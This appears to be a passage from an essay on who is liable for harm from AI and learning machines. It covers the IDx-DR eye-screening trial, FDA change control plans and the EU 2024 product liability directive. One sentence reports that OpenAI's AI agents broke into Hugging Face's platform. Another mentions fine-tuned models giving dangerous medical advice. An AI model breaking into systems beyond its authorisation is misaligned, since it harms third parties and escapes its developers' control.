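For example, suppose a cancer test uses ten yes-or-no features of a cell, such as whether its nucleus is enlarged. A rule may require each feature to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules. For an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, the learner needs

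*m* ≥ 100 × (10.99 + 3.00) ≈ 1,399 examples.

If there is only one rule, ln|*H*| is zero, and the bound reduces to the rule of three, which requires 300 examples. The bound requires the other 1,099 because the machine chooses its rule from the set *H*.

A neural network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so by the same calculation it would need about 2.2 billion examples. Developers therefore rarely rely on this bound. They train the network on whatever data they have and then test it on new cases, where the trained network counts as a single rule.

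### What the bound leaves out

Marino and Tamburrini doubt that the theory applies to most practical problems. It assumes that the set of rules contains a close approximation of the correct one, which is hard to verify if the task is to recognise tigers in photographs. It also assumes that no photograph in the training set is mislabelled. Other versions of PAC learning relax both assumptions but require more data. Without the assumption that some rule is perfect, a standard bound for the cancer example requires about 73,000 training examples instead of 1,399.

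The guarantee also covers only cases from the same distribution as the examples. PAC learning meets this condition by drawing examples at random, but a hospital's patients are not a random sample of everyone who will ever take the test. Developers therefore have to assume that their data are representative, and this assumption is often false when they sell the program to a different kind of clinic.

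Finally, an error rate gives every error the same weight, and Marino and Tamburrini warn that the rare errors may be disastrous. Two cancer tests could both be wrong 1% of the time, one by sending healthy people for a second biopsy and the other by sending people with cancer home. Developers can partly address this by reporting the two types of error separately, as medical researchers normally do.

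### The IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR is a program that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. In April 2018 it became the first medical AI that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office take two photographs of each eye, and within seconds the program reports whether it detected more than mild disease. Patients with a positive result then see an eye specialist.

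Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, describe the trial behind this decision. They enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites who had diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The staff who operated the system had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Certified photographers separately took wider, stereoscopic photographs of the same eyes, as well as scans. Three expert readers at a specialist centre graded the photographs by majority vote. Neither the photographers nor the readers knew the program's results.

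IDx, which made the program, paid for the trial. To prevent IDx from tampering with the program, a contractor locked it before the trial began and denied the company access to it until the data were final. The weights could not change, so the results apply to one fixed version.

Abràmoff and colleagues could compare the program with the experts for 819 people:

| | Experts found more than mild disease | Experts found no or mild disease |
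|---|---|---|
| Program reported disease | 173 | 65 |
| Program reported no disease | 25 | 556 |

Sensitivity is the proportion of people with the disease whom a test detects, here 173 out of 198. Specificity is the proportion of people without it whom the test correctly clears, here 556 out of 621. The official figures, from a statistical model, are 87.2% for sensitivity and 90.7% for specificity. The specificity figure includes a correction because the researchers recruited extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes to find enough cases.

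The program exceeded the sensitivity target of 85%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target. The trial's hypothesis test was designed to rule out a sensitivity of 75% or less, and it did. Another 40 people had no usable expert grading. If the program had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

The average error rate also doesn't show how the program performs at different levels of severity. The program caught all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced form, but with so few cases its miss rate could still be as high as 17%, according to an exact version of the rule of three. Although the trial was large enough to measure the average error rate, it included too few advanced cases to show much about how often the program makes the worst errors.

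Human doctors miss cases too. In earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same standard. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. So for many patients, the realistic alternative to IDx-DR is no test, much as it is for the villagers in Matthias's example.

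### The same test in a hospital

An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory, ten percentage points higher than in the trial. Performance can change again when a hospital adopts the system. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues tested it on 875 inpatients at a German diabetes hospital (*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, 2026). Staff could not obtain images from 92 patients, and the program rejected the images of another 228 as unusable, so 36.6% of the patients got no result. In the trial, the program had rejected the images of only 4% of patients.

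Much of the difference probably comes from how staff used the system. In the trial, staff could retake poor photographs, and if that failed they used drops to widen the patient's pupils, which almost a quarter of participants needed. Hunfeld's team did neither, because they wanted a procedure that was quick and safe without an eye doctor present. Among patients with pupils narrower than 3 mm, the program could analyse only 32%. Staff also differed in skill. One nurse failed to get an image from 15.8% of patients and another from 3.3%.

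When the program did produce a result, it rated the disease less severe than an eye doctor did in 4.8% of patients and more severe in 41.0%. Hunfeld and colleagues consider the overestimates harmless to patients. These figures are not directly comparable with the trial's, because the German version distinguishes four grades of disease and the doctors examined the eyes themselves.

An error rate therefore applies to a particular combination of software, camera, staff and patients. A manufacturer that publishes one has to describe those conditions, just as the manual for a simpler machine describes proper use. A hospital that decides against eye drops takes on some responsibility for the patients who get no result, and has to arrange another examination for them, especially since patients with serious eye disease were often the hardest to photograph. In the trial, 10 of the 33 people whose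 images the program rejected had more than mild disease.

### Who answers for a missed case

The 25 cases that IDx-DR missed in the trial are a problem for the functional framework. A program with a sensitivity of 87% performs as its manufacturer specified when it misses 13 of every 100 cases. Since nothing malfunctioned, the framework assigns responsibility to the operator, a family doctor who did not interpret the images and may not be able to.

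The manufacturer, now called Digital Diagnostics, assumes liability for the AI's performance because the system is fully autonomous, according to *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary that defends the device. *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms* reports that Abràmoff, who led the trial, has proposed this as a general rule. Under his proposal, the creator of an autonomous system would be liable for harm if the clinic used it properly and for its approved purpose, and the clinic would be responsible for using it properly. Clinicians would remain liable when a system only assists them and they can judge its output for themselves.

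The American Medical Association also recommends that developers of autonomous systems accept liability and carry insurance, according to *Current status and practical considerations of artificial intelligence use*. But few companies have done so. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) calls the arrangement for IDx-DR "innovative but exceptional".

This is a good solution for the doctor, who would otherwise be an ideal liability sink. The benefit to the patient is less clear. A company that accepts liability for performance may not have to pay for every missed case, and it could argue that a miss within the published error rate is not evidence of a defect. The patient would then know whom to sue but would have a weak claim.

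A clinic would also find it hard to prove that its copy of the program performs worse than promised. If the clinic tests 20 people who have the disease, at a miss rate of 13% it should expect 2.6 misses, but there is an 11% chance of five or more. The clinic may not learn about the misses, because nobody refers those patients to a specialist. Only someone who collects results from many clinics can tell whether the program meets its specification. The manufacturer is usually in the best position to do this, which is a further reason to hold it responsible for the program's performance.

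### London's defence of opaque tools

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine should accept opaque systems if careful studies show that they are accurate and reliable for a specific task. He noted that doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) also cites his observation that experienced clinicians often judge a patient's condition as a whole and document little of their reasoning. London sees no good reason to require explanations from software if medicine permits these practices.

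The German study partly supports London. Without looking inside the program, Hunfeld and colleagues identified narrow pupils, cataracts and one model of camera as likely reasons for missing results, which is information a hospital can act on. However, the study also shows how much the phrase "for a specific task" has to cover, since a change in procedure was enough to leave a third of patients without a diagnosis.

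Digital Diagnostics does not rely on London's argument. It designed IDx-DR with separate detectors for known signs of the disease, such as small haemorrhages and fatty deposits, and another algorithm that combines their outputs. *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence* therefore denies that the system is a black box. This is only partly true. A specialist can check whether a detector has marked a real haemorrhage, but most of the detectors are themselves neural networks, trained on over a million small pieces of retinal images.

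Lang and colleagues object that responsibility gaps remain even when a validated system meets the standard of care. In their main example, a radiologist believes a tumour is malignant, but an AI that is more accurate than he is reports with high confidence that it is benign. The radiologist has disagreed with the AI before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour turns out to be malignant, and the patient dies.

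One response is to treat the death like a defective item from a factory. Manufacturers and their customers often agree on an "acceptable quality limit", such as 2.5% defective items in a batch, and the FDA applies such limits to surgical gloves. A diagnostic program that is right 97.5% of the time might meet a similar standard, in which case nobody did anything wrong. Lang and colleagues reject this conclusion and propose that clinicians, hospitals and developers voluntarily take some responsibility even though they are not strictly to blame.

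But the radiologist may have been at fault in a more ordinary way. Suppose he is right about 90% of tumours and the AI about 95%, and that their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The AI is right and he is wrong in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%. When they disagree, the AI is therefore right only

9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 4.5) ≈ 68% of the time.

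The radiologist was right that the AI was probably correct, but a 32% chance of cancer is still a strong reason for a biopsy, which is far less harmful than an untreated tumour. Matthias's programmer understood this and designed the lung-cancer test to report cancer in doubtful cases. The radiologist, or the hospital that told him how to use the AI, treated an accuracy figure as a recommendation. The case for a responsibility gap would be stronger if the hospital had required a biopsy after any disagreement, and both the AI and the radiologist had missed the cancer.

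London's argument about whether hospitals may use an opaque tool is convincing, but it does not show that nobody owes the family an explanation. A doctor may do nothing wrong by prescribing a drug with a known rare side effect, but would still be expected to explain the choice to a patient who suffers that effect.

### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

A trial like the one for IDx-DR tests a locked program. If the manufacturer retrains the program, the results may no longer apply, but applying to the FDA again for every improvement would be slow. In December 2022 the US Congress explicitly authorized the agency to approve a "predetermined change control plan", in which a manufacturer describes changes before making them. The FDA published its final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

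A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make. They must keep the device within its intended use. The description also covers whether updates will be automatic or manual, and whether every copy will receive the same update or each site its own.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the program, test it against fixed acceptance criteria, and then release the update and inform users.
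- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

The maker of an eye test might want it to work with a second camera. Its plan would allow engineers to retrain the detectors on pictures from this camera and would require a test on 400 new patients with the disease. In that test, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity would have to be at least 85%, and the program would have to catch all 60 patients with the most advanced form.

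The retrained program detects 356 of the 400, or 89%, with an interval from about 86 to 92%, so it passes the first criterion. But it misses two of the 60 advanced cases, so the company cannot release it, even though its average sensitivity is better than before. The engineers add more advanced cases to the training data and test a second version on new patients. If that version passes, the company can release it without another application. If the company also wants the program to detect glaucoma, it needs a new application, because that is a different intended use.

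It matters that the test patients are new, because engineers who try many versions on the same patients will eventually find one that passes by luck. Under the PAC bound, a single version needs 2,996 error-free trials to support an error rate below 1 in 1,000. If the engineers choose among 20 versions, |*H*| is 20 and they need 5,992.

Change control plans address one of Matthias's strongest points, that tests of a machine soon go out of date if it keeps learning. Under such a plan, the specification covers how the machine may change as well as what it does today. The manufacturer cannot predict the new weights, but it can refuse to release them if they fail the test, which is the kind of control that the elevator's manufacturer gave up. The protection is weaker if updates are automatic, because no engineer looks at a version before it reaches patients. It also depends on the acceptance criteria.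 A company that forgot to require a separate test for advanced cases would have released the first version with the FDA's permission.

The plans concern permission to sell a device, not liability for harm. Europe's new product liability rules deal with updates more directly.

### Whether a retrained system is the same system

If a manufacturer retrains a program every month, it may be unclear whether the program that harmed a patient in June is the same one regulators approved in January. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, offers a criterion for deciding this, building on work by Carrara and Vermaas, who identify artefacts by their function and operating principles combined.

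On Ferrario's account, a system at one time is the same as a system at another time if and only if:

1. both have the same technical function, such as predicting a disease from photographs of the eye;
2. both are subject to the same commitments, such as "maintain accuracy above 90%";
3. both fulfil these commitments to the same level.

Designers decide how to measure the level. In Ferrario's simplest example, it is 1 if accuracy is at least 90%, 0.5 if accuracy is between 70 and 90%, and 0 if accuracy is lower. By this measure, a program that improves from 91 to 95% after retraining is still the same program, but it becomes a different one if its accuracy drops to 85%, even if its weights are the same and only the patients have changed.

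Ferrario also imagines a company that sells two hospitals copies of a program for finding small bone fractures. One hospital retrains its copy often, with carefully chosen data, while the other does so rarely and without proper checks. The copies soon perform differently, and Ferrario concludes that they are no longer the same system, even if a surgeon at the second hospital tells patients they are. This is a useful warning about updates that differ from site to site, because a trial of one copy is no longer evidence about the other.

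The criterion gives odd results when used to assign responsibility. Two parcel-sorting machines with different networks count as identical if they perform equally well, even if different companies built them. Someone injured by one of them needs to know which company built it. A manufacturer could also argue that its program ceased to exist when its accuracy dropped, so the program that harmed the patient was not the one it sold. A court would do better to ask who released the program, who retrained it and who was supposed to notice the decline.

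The criterion also conflicts with one of Ferrario's examples, in which a bug causes an exercise app to deteriorate and engineers restore its original performance by replacing its model. Ferrario says that the old app did not persist, so the company may be justified in selling the new one as a new product. But the function, commitments and level are the same as at the start, so by the formal criterion it is the same app. To avoid this conflict, the criterion would have to consider what happened between the two points in time it compares.

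Even so, the first two conditions are close to what the FDA requires. An update under a change control plan must preserve the intended use and meet the agreed criteria. The FDA only has to decide whether the existing approval covers the updated software, not whether it is numerically the same device.

### How researchers see their own part

*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making* (2023) argues that leaving clinicians with all the responsibility is unfair, and that companies that develop medical AI software should accept some of the moral responsibility and help to pay if something goes wrong. Others would extend this to the scientists whose research makes the software possible, some of whom work on it long before any company applies for approval.

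*Suspended responsibility* (Willem, Buyx and Müller, 2025, in *Publication on Responsibility in Healthcare AI*) examines an interdisciplinary consortium that works on machine learning for medical decisions. Its researchers were asked about their responsibility for what happens after their results reach the clinic. They pointed out that this happens later and elsewhere, with other people in charge. They also described tensions within science. Willem and colleagues call the outcome a "suspension of responsibility" and see it as an obstacle to including scientists in schemes of shared responsibility.

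The researchers have a point, since someone who publishes a method for finding haemorrhages in photographs does not decide whether a German hospital uses eye drops. But the researchers know which patients were in their data and where the method failed, and later developers may have no other way of finding out. It is reasonable to blame them for concealing a known weakness, but not for a hospital's decision years later. In cases between these two, it is reasonable at least to ask them to explain their choices, which takes little work if they have kept good records.

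Sharing responsibility more widely can make it harder for patients to find anyone who will help them. *A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives* (2026) reports that developers and clinicians mostly thought no single person or organisation could be responsible for a medical AI system. Most patients were more concerned with who would help them if a prediction was wrong or caused distress.

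## The European Union's 2024 product liability directive

A change control plan determines whether a company may sell a retrained program, but not who pays if the program hurts someone. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets the European Union's rules on payment. It applies to products that first reach the market or go into use from 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive that already made producers pay for harm from defective products without proof of fault, the kind of rule that Marino and Tamburrini cited against Matthias.

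The 2024 directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and this includes AI systems. Lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product under the old rules. The software's developer counts as the manufacturer. The main exception is free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

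### Expected safety

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The manufacturer's specification doesn't decide the matter. In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the European Parliament and Council add that the test concerns safety, not fitness for use, and that the expectations are those of the public at large. Dr Geyser's hair remover would be defective under this test, even though it removed hair as promised.

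The 1985 directive contained much the same test. It avoids Vaesen's problem that nobody can list everything a shaver must not do, because a court can decide after the accident whether people were entitled to expect better. However, the public knows what to expect of a candle but has no settled expectations of a robot that teaches itself to walk, so the robot's manufacturer has to guess what a court will decide.

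The directive also makes it harder for a manufacturer to use the manual to hand over responsibility to the buyer, as Matthias describes. A court takes instructions and warnings into account, but a manufacturer cannot escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. The same presumably applies to published error rates, so the maker of an eye test that misses 13% of cases could not escape liability just by publishing that figure. A court might well find, though, that nobody is entitled to expect a test that never misses.

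Courts must also consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product. As in ISO 21448, this includes some misuse. The recitals mention users who lose concentration and the predictable behaviour of children.

### Machines that change after the sale

The circumstances listed in Article 7 include the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after it reaches the market. Under the corresponding recital, a company that chooses to build a machine capable of surprising behaviour should still be liable for the harm that behaviour causes, which is close to a direct reply to Matthias. But recitals only guide the interpretation of the articles, and learning is only one of several circumstances. A court still has to find that the product was not safe enough.

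Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. The maker of the learning elevator would have relied on this defence, since the software changed its own parameters after it was installed in the building. Article 11 rules out the defence if the defect is due to software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, as long as the cause was within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can supply updates counts as having control.

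Matthias used "control" to mean the manufacturer's ability to predict and prevent what the machine did, whereas a company can have legal control over a robot without any idea of what it is learning. The legal definition is still sensible, because a company that can send a robot new software can usually also cap its speed or switch off the learning, which is enough to prevent many accidents that nobody could predict in detail.

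The rule is weaker for a machine that learns offline and cannot receive updates. Its manufacturer could argue that the dangerous behaviour did not exist when the machine was sold. The injured person would reply that the machine was defective from the start because it lacked a limit on what it could learn. The recital on unexpected behaviour favours the injured person. Even so, a manufacturer may be tempted to give up its ability to repair its machines, especially since the directive creates no duty to provide updates.

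Learning can turn a machine into a new product for legal purposes. Claims normally expire ten years after a product reaches the market, but a "substantial modification" starts a new period, and the recitals mention continuous learning as a possible cause of such a modification. Unless product safety rules set another threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and changes the hazard or raises the risk. This test is more useful to a court than Ferrario's criterion for whether a retrained system is still the same system, because the manufacturer's original product still exists after it loses accuracy.

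According to *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an overview by the law firm Jones Day, a substantial modification or update may also bring an older product under the new rules. A robot sold under the old law in November 2026 could therefore, in principle, come under the new one if learning substantially modified it.

### Proof when nobody understands the machine

A person injured by an opaque machine may be unable to say what was wrong with it. Article 9 helps with the part of this problem caused by secrecy. Once the claimant has made a plausible case, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, and the manufacturer may have to compile new documents. The court can also take measures to protect trade secrets.

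Through disclosure, a claimant could get evidence such as test results and complaints from other customers. Disclosure helps less if the manufacturer does not understand the machine either, since no company can hand over a list of everything its network has learned.

Article 10 therefore allows courts to presume some of what the claimant would otherwise have to prove. They presume that the product was defective if:

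- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule that is meant to prevent this kind of damage, which includes lacking a log that the law requires;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary or foreseeable use.

The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes, which is similar to Matthias's candle. Assigning responsibility by function therefore still works in the easy cases. If a defect is established and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage.

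A more general presumption covers harder cases. It applies if the claimant faces "excessive difficulties" despite the disclosure, in particular because of technical complexity, and shows that a defect or a causal link is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of complexity, and claimants do not have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes their case hard to prove.

Suppose a judge considers it 60% probable that a machine's learned behaviour was unsafe. If national law demands a high degree of probability, the claim would ordinarily fail. With the presumption, it may succeed unless the manufacturer can show that there was no defect. The directive does not define "likely" as a percentage. Not knowing what a network has learned is then a disadvantage for the company that sold it as well as for the person it injured, which gives the company a reason to keep good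 logs.

Even with the presumption, a patient whose eye disease a program missed would have to show that a defect was likely, and one miss is weak evidence of a defect in a program that is expected to miss some cases.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A manufacturer does not have to pay if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development risk defence. It brings the knowledge condition back into a law that otherwise does not require fault, but the test is the most advanced knowledge that was accessible, regardless of what the company itself knew.

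To use this defence, the manufacturer has to show that the *defect* was undiscoverable, which is much harder than showing that it could not predict what the machine would do or that an accident would follow. In the elevator's case, a simulation could have revealed that the software sometimes leaves people waiting.

The models trained on insecure code are a harder case. Until researchers reported the effect in 2025, even experts did not expect such training to worsen the models' answers on other subjects, although asking 50 ordinary questions would probably have revealed the problem. A company that sold such a model before then could not have used the defence if a defect counts as discoverable whenever an existing test would reveal it. It perhaps could have if someone must also have had a reason to run the test. The first reading seems closer to the directive's wording, and it would make the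 company liable even though blaming it would be harsh.

The defence also weakens over time if the product remains under the manufacturer's control, because knowledge gained after the sale counts too. A company that still updates its software therefore has to keep up with new research.

Member states may keep existing rules that exclude the defence, or exclude it for particular kinds of products if the public interest justifies this. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of all 27 states by the law firm Reed Smith, reports that Finland will continue to exclude it. Hungary restricts it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

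### A robot that learns to run

Suppose that in February 2027 a company sells a four-legged household robot, an updated version of the robot dog that Matthias imagined. It fetches things, learns to move in ways that use less battery power, and receives updates over the internet. The manual warns that the robot adapts its movements and that small children should not be left alone with it. At first it walks at 0.8 metres per second. By June it has learned to run at 2 metres per second, and it knocks over a three-year-old girl and breaks her arm.

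The robot fetched things and saved its battery as promised, so under the functional framework her parents would be responsible as its operators. Under the directive, a court would reason differently:

1. The robot and its software are a product, and a broken arm is personal injury (Articles 4 and 6).
2. Children are a foreseeable part of a household, and the warning does not make an unsafe robot safe. At the higher speed it has (2 ÷ 0.8)² = 6.25 times as much kinetic energy. A court would probably find that people are entitled to expect a speed limit near children, and that the robot was defective without one (Article 7).
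3. The parents can ask for movement logs, test reports and similar complaints (Article 9). Running may not be an obvious malfunction, since the robot was supposed to find new ways of moving. But if the logs confirm its speed, the defect is fairly easy to prove, and the court can presume causation because being knocked over is typical of a robot that moves too fast. If there are no usable logs, a neighbour's video of the robot running might be enough to show that a defect was likely (Article 10).
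4. The company cannot argue that the gait developed after the sale, because it could have updated the software. It cannot plausibly call the defect undiscoverable either, since a few weeks of learning in a test apartment would have shown that the robot speeds up (Article 11).
5. The company could object that the parents were not watching. A court may reduce compensation if the injured person was at fault, or someone for whom the injured person is responsible. A three-year-old is not responsible for her parents, so on this wording their carelessness does not reduce her claim (Article 13).

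The parents' conduct could matter more if the company had sent out an update in May that limited the robot's speed and they had ignored it. The company could then argue that it had supplied a safety update, although it would still have sold the robot without the limit.

The girl can claim her medical costs, and compensation for pain if national law provides for it. The family can claim for a vase that the robot broke, but not for the robot itself. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky 2026), a guide for small software businesses in Austria, points out that the old €500 deductible for property damage disappears. If another company made the defective learning software, each company can be liable for the full amount, and the two can settle their shares between themselves. The family therefore does not have to solve the problem of many hands before it gets any money.

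Article 13 also works against liability sinks, because a third party's contribution to an accident does not reduce what the manufacturer owes. If Uber had tested its car under these rules, and if such a test counts as putting a product into service, a court could not have reduced the claim of Herzberg's family on the ground that the test driver was watching television. It could still have reduced the claim if it found Herzberg herself at fault for where she crossed.

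### What the directive leaves out

A judgment for the girl would not establish that anyone deserved blame. Liability under the directive does not require fault, so a company may have to pay even if every engineer worked carefully. The legislators justify this as a fair way to divide the risks of modern technology. The parents might get something like an explanation through disclosure, but only as evidence in a lawsuit, and parts of it might be blacked out.

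The directive does not cover many losses. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and any data used professionally. Privacy violations, discrimination and purely financial losses do not trigger liability by themselves, though victims may have claims under other laws.

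The executive in Matthias's elevator would therefore get nothing under the directive, since a missed meeting is a purely financial loss, however defective the elevator was. The exclusion of purely financial losses also affects AI agents that handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) mentions that the bank JPMorgan leaves customers to bear an AI agent's losses. It contrasts such losses with injuries to people, for which the agent's seller is liable without fault.

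### National laws four days before the deadline

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the new law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October. In Austria, consultation on a ministry's draft ended on 12 November, but as of 4 December Januschewsky could find no government bill.

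A directive binds governments, not companies, so in a country that misses the deadline for adopting it into national law, an injured person generally cannot rely on it against a manufacturer. Judges there must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

The new directive originally covered products placed on the market after 9 December, and the old one still covers those placed on it before that date, so neither would have covered products first sold on 9 December itself. A correction in May 2026 changed the new directive's wording to "after 8 December".

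States are not supposed to be stricter or more lenient than the directive unless it allows them to be. Even so, Reed Smith found that Finland and Sweden had drafted a less demanding version of "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumption easier to obtain. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that such differences may lead claimants to seek out the most favourable courts. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) notes that German judges will have to work out when a software error justifies compensation.

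### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which concerned claims based on fault. It would have let courts order providers of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence. Under certain conditions, courts could also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused what the system did. These rules would have helped some victims whose losses the product liability directive excludes, such as job applicants whom a hiring program discriminated against. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

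In October 2026 members of the European Parliament argued about bringing back AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, for which people hold the manufacturer liable. The new product liability rules will treat software that burns down a house much like the charger, so her comparison is weaker criticism than it sounds. Her argument is stronger for losses without injury or property damage, and for harm that occurs during development. That summer, AI agents from OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face is a company, so it could not claim under the product liability directive even if the agents counted as a product on the market.

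Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the EU's AI Act, argues that the Act allows authorities to fine companies, but that a fine does not compensate the victim, who still has to prove fault and causation. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, also reports the Commission's defence. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said that national governments had been very reluctant, that no agreement was in sight, and that the AI Act and the product liability directive already cover certain aspects of liability.

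Opponents of new rules also argue that Europe already has enough. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has repeatedly said the AI Act is sufficient to deal with autonomous agents. This does not address Benifei's objection, because preventing harm is a different task from compensating for it. The Swedish conservative Arba Kokalari worries that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese ones. Her concern about costs is reasonable, but liability rules for products sold in Europe also apply to foreign manufacturers, and their importers can be liable too.

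A much stricter regime would drop the requirement of a defect and make developers pay for all harm their systems cause. Victims would no longer have to argue about how much safety people are entitled to expect. But the maker of an eye test would have to pay for every missed case, including those a good specialist would have missed, and might stop selling the test to clinics whose patients have no alternative. The case for such a rule is stronger where victims get no benefit from the system and cannot protect themselves from it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has floated a liability framework closer to this narrower idea, for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Van Sparrentak wants a liability act that would cover the testing and development of AI more generally.

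## California's ban on blaming the AI, and the suit against OpenAI

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. Unlike the European directive, the section does not create liability without fault, so someone who sues for negligence still has to show that the defendant was careless.

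The section covers many defendants. A company that fine-tunes another company's model has modified it, and a hospital that runs a diagnostic program has used it. The definition of AI is also broad, covering any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Matthias's elevator would therefore probably qualify.

Defendants keep their other arguments. They may still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that other people or companies were at fault.

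### A defence that had never worked

The section began as Assembly Bill 316. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill for a June 2025 hearing, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), there were no examples of defendants using the defence successfully. Its one example of an attempt came from Canada. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him just over $800.

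The bill's supporters included trade unions and consumer groups. One of its two sponsors, the Organization for Social Media Safety, did not want to wait decades while courts dealt with new theories that the AI, not the company, was responsible. Another supporter, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, called the bill a small step because it would not make it easier for injured people to prove their case.

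TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. They accepted its aim but feared that courts would exclude all evidence about an AI system, even when it was relevant to causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. The committee replied that defendants could still present such evidence. The version it examined did not mention this, but the final text expressly allows evidence on those three subjects.

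Nobody has won with the banned defence, but the ban could matter more as AI agents become more independent. In negligence law, an unforeseeable act by an independent person, called a "superseding cause", can free an earlier wrongdoer from liability. If a builder leaves a pit uncovered and a stranger deliberately pushes someone into it, the builder may not be liable. A company might have argued that an AI agent that plans and acts by itself for days is like that stranger, and the ban seems to block this argument.

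California's ban does not affect Matthias's argument, because that argument is about what people can predict, and defendants may still say that they could not have predicted the harm.

### Foreseeability in negligence law

California's general rule is that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill". Foreseeability first matters when a court decides whether the defendant had a duty to take care. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), a truck driver had stopped beside a freeway to eat a snack. A pickup veered off the road and hit the truck, and the pickup's driver died. The truck driver could not have known that this man would leave the road, but the Supreme Court of California held that foreseeability does not have to be so specific at this stage. Courts ask whether the general kind of conduct is likely enough to cause the kind of harm that occurred,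 and vehicles sometimes leave freeways.

Foreseeability matters again when a jury decides whether the defendant was careless. In 1947 the federal judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. The relevant probability is what a reasonable person would have estimated beforehand.

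The company that unknowingly fine-tuned a model on flawed code and sold it as a programming assistant could have tested it with an afternoon of varied questions. Suppose the test would have cost $500, and dangerous medical advice from the model could do $1 million of harm. In 2024, a reasonable developer might have put the probability of such harm at 1 in 100,000, making *P* × *L* only $10. Now that researchers have published the effect, the estimate might be 1 in 1,000, making *P* × *L* $1,000. Skipping the test was therefore reasonable in 2024 but is negligent today. Courts rarely calculate with actual numbers, but they do weigh these considerations.

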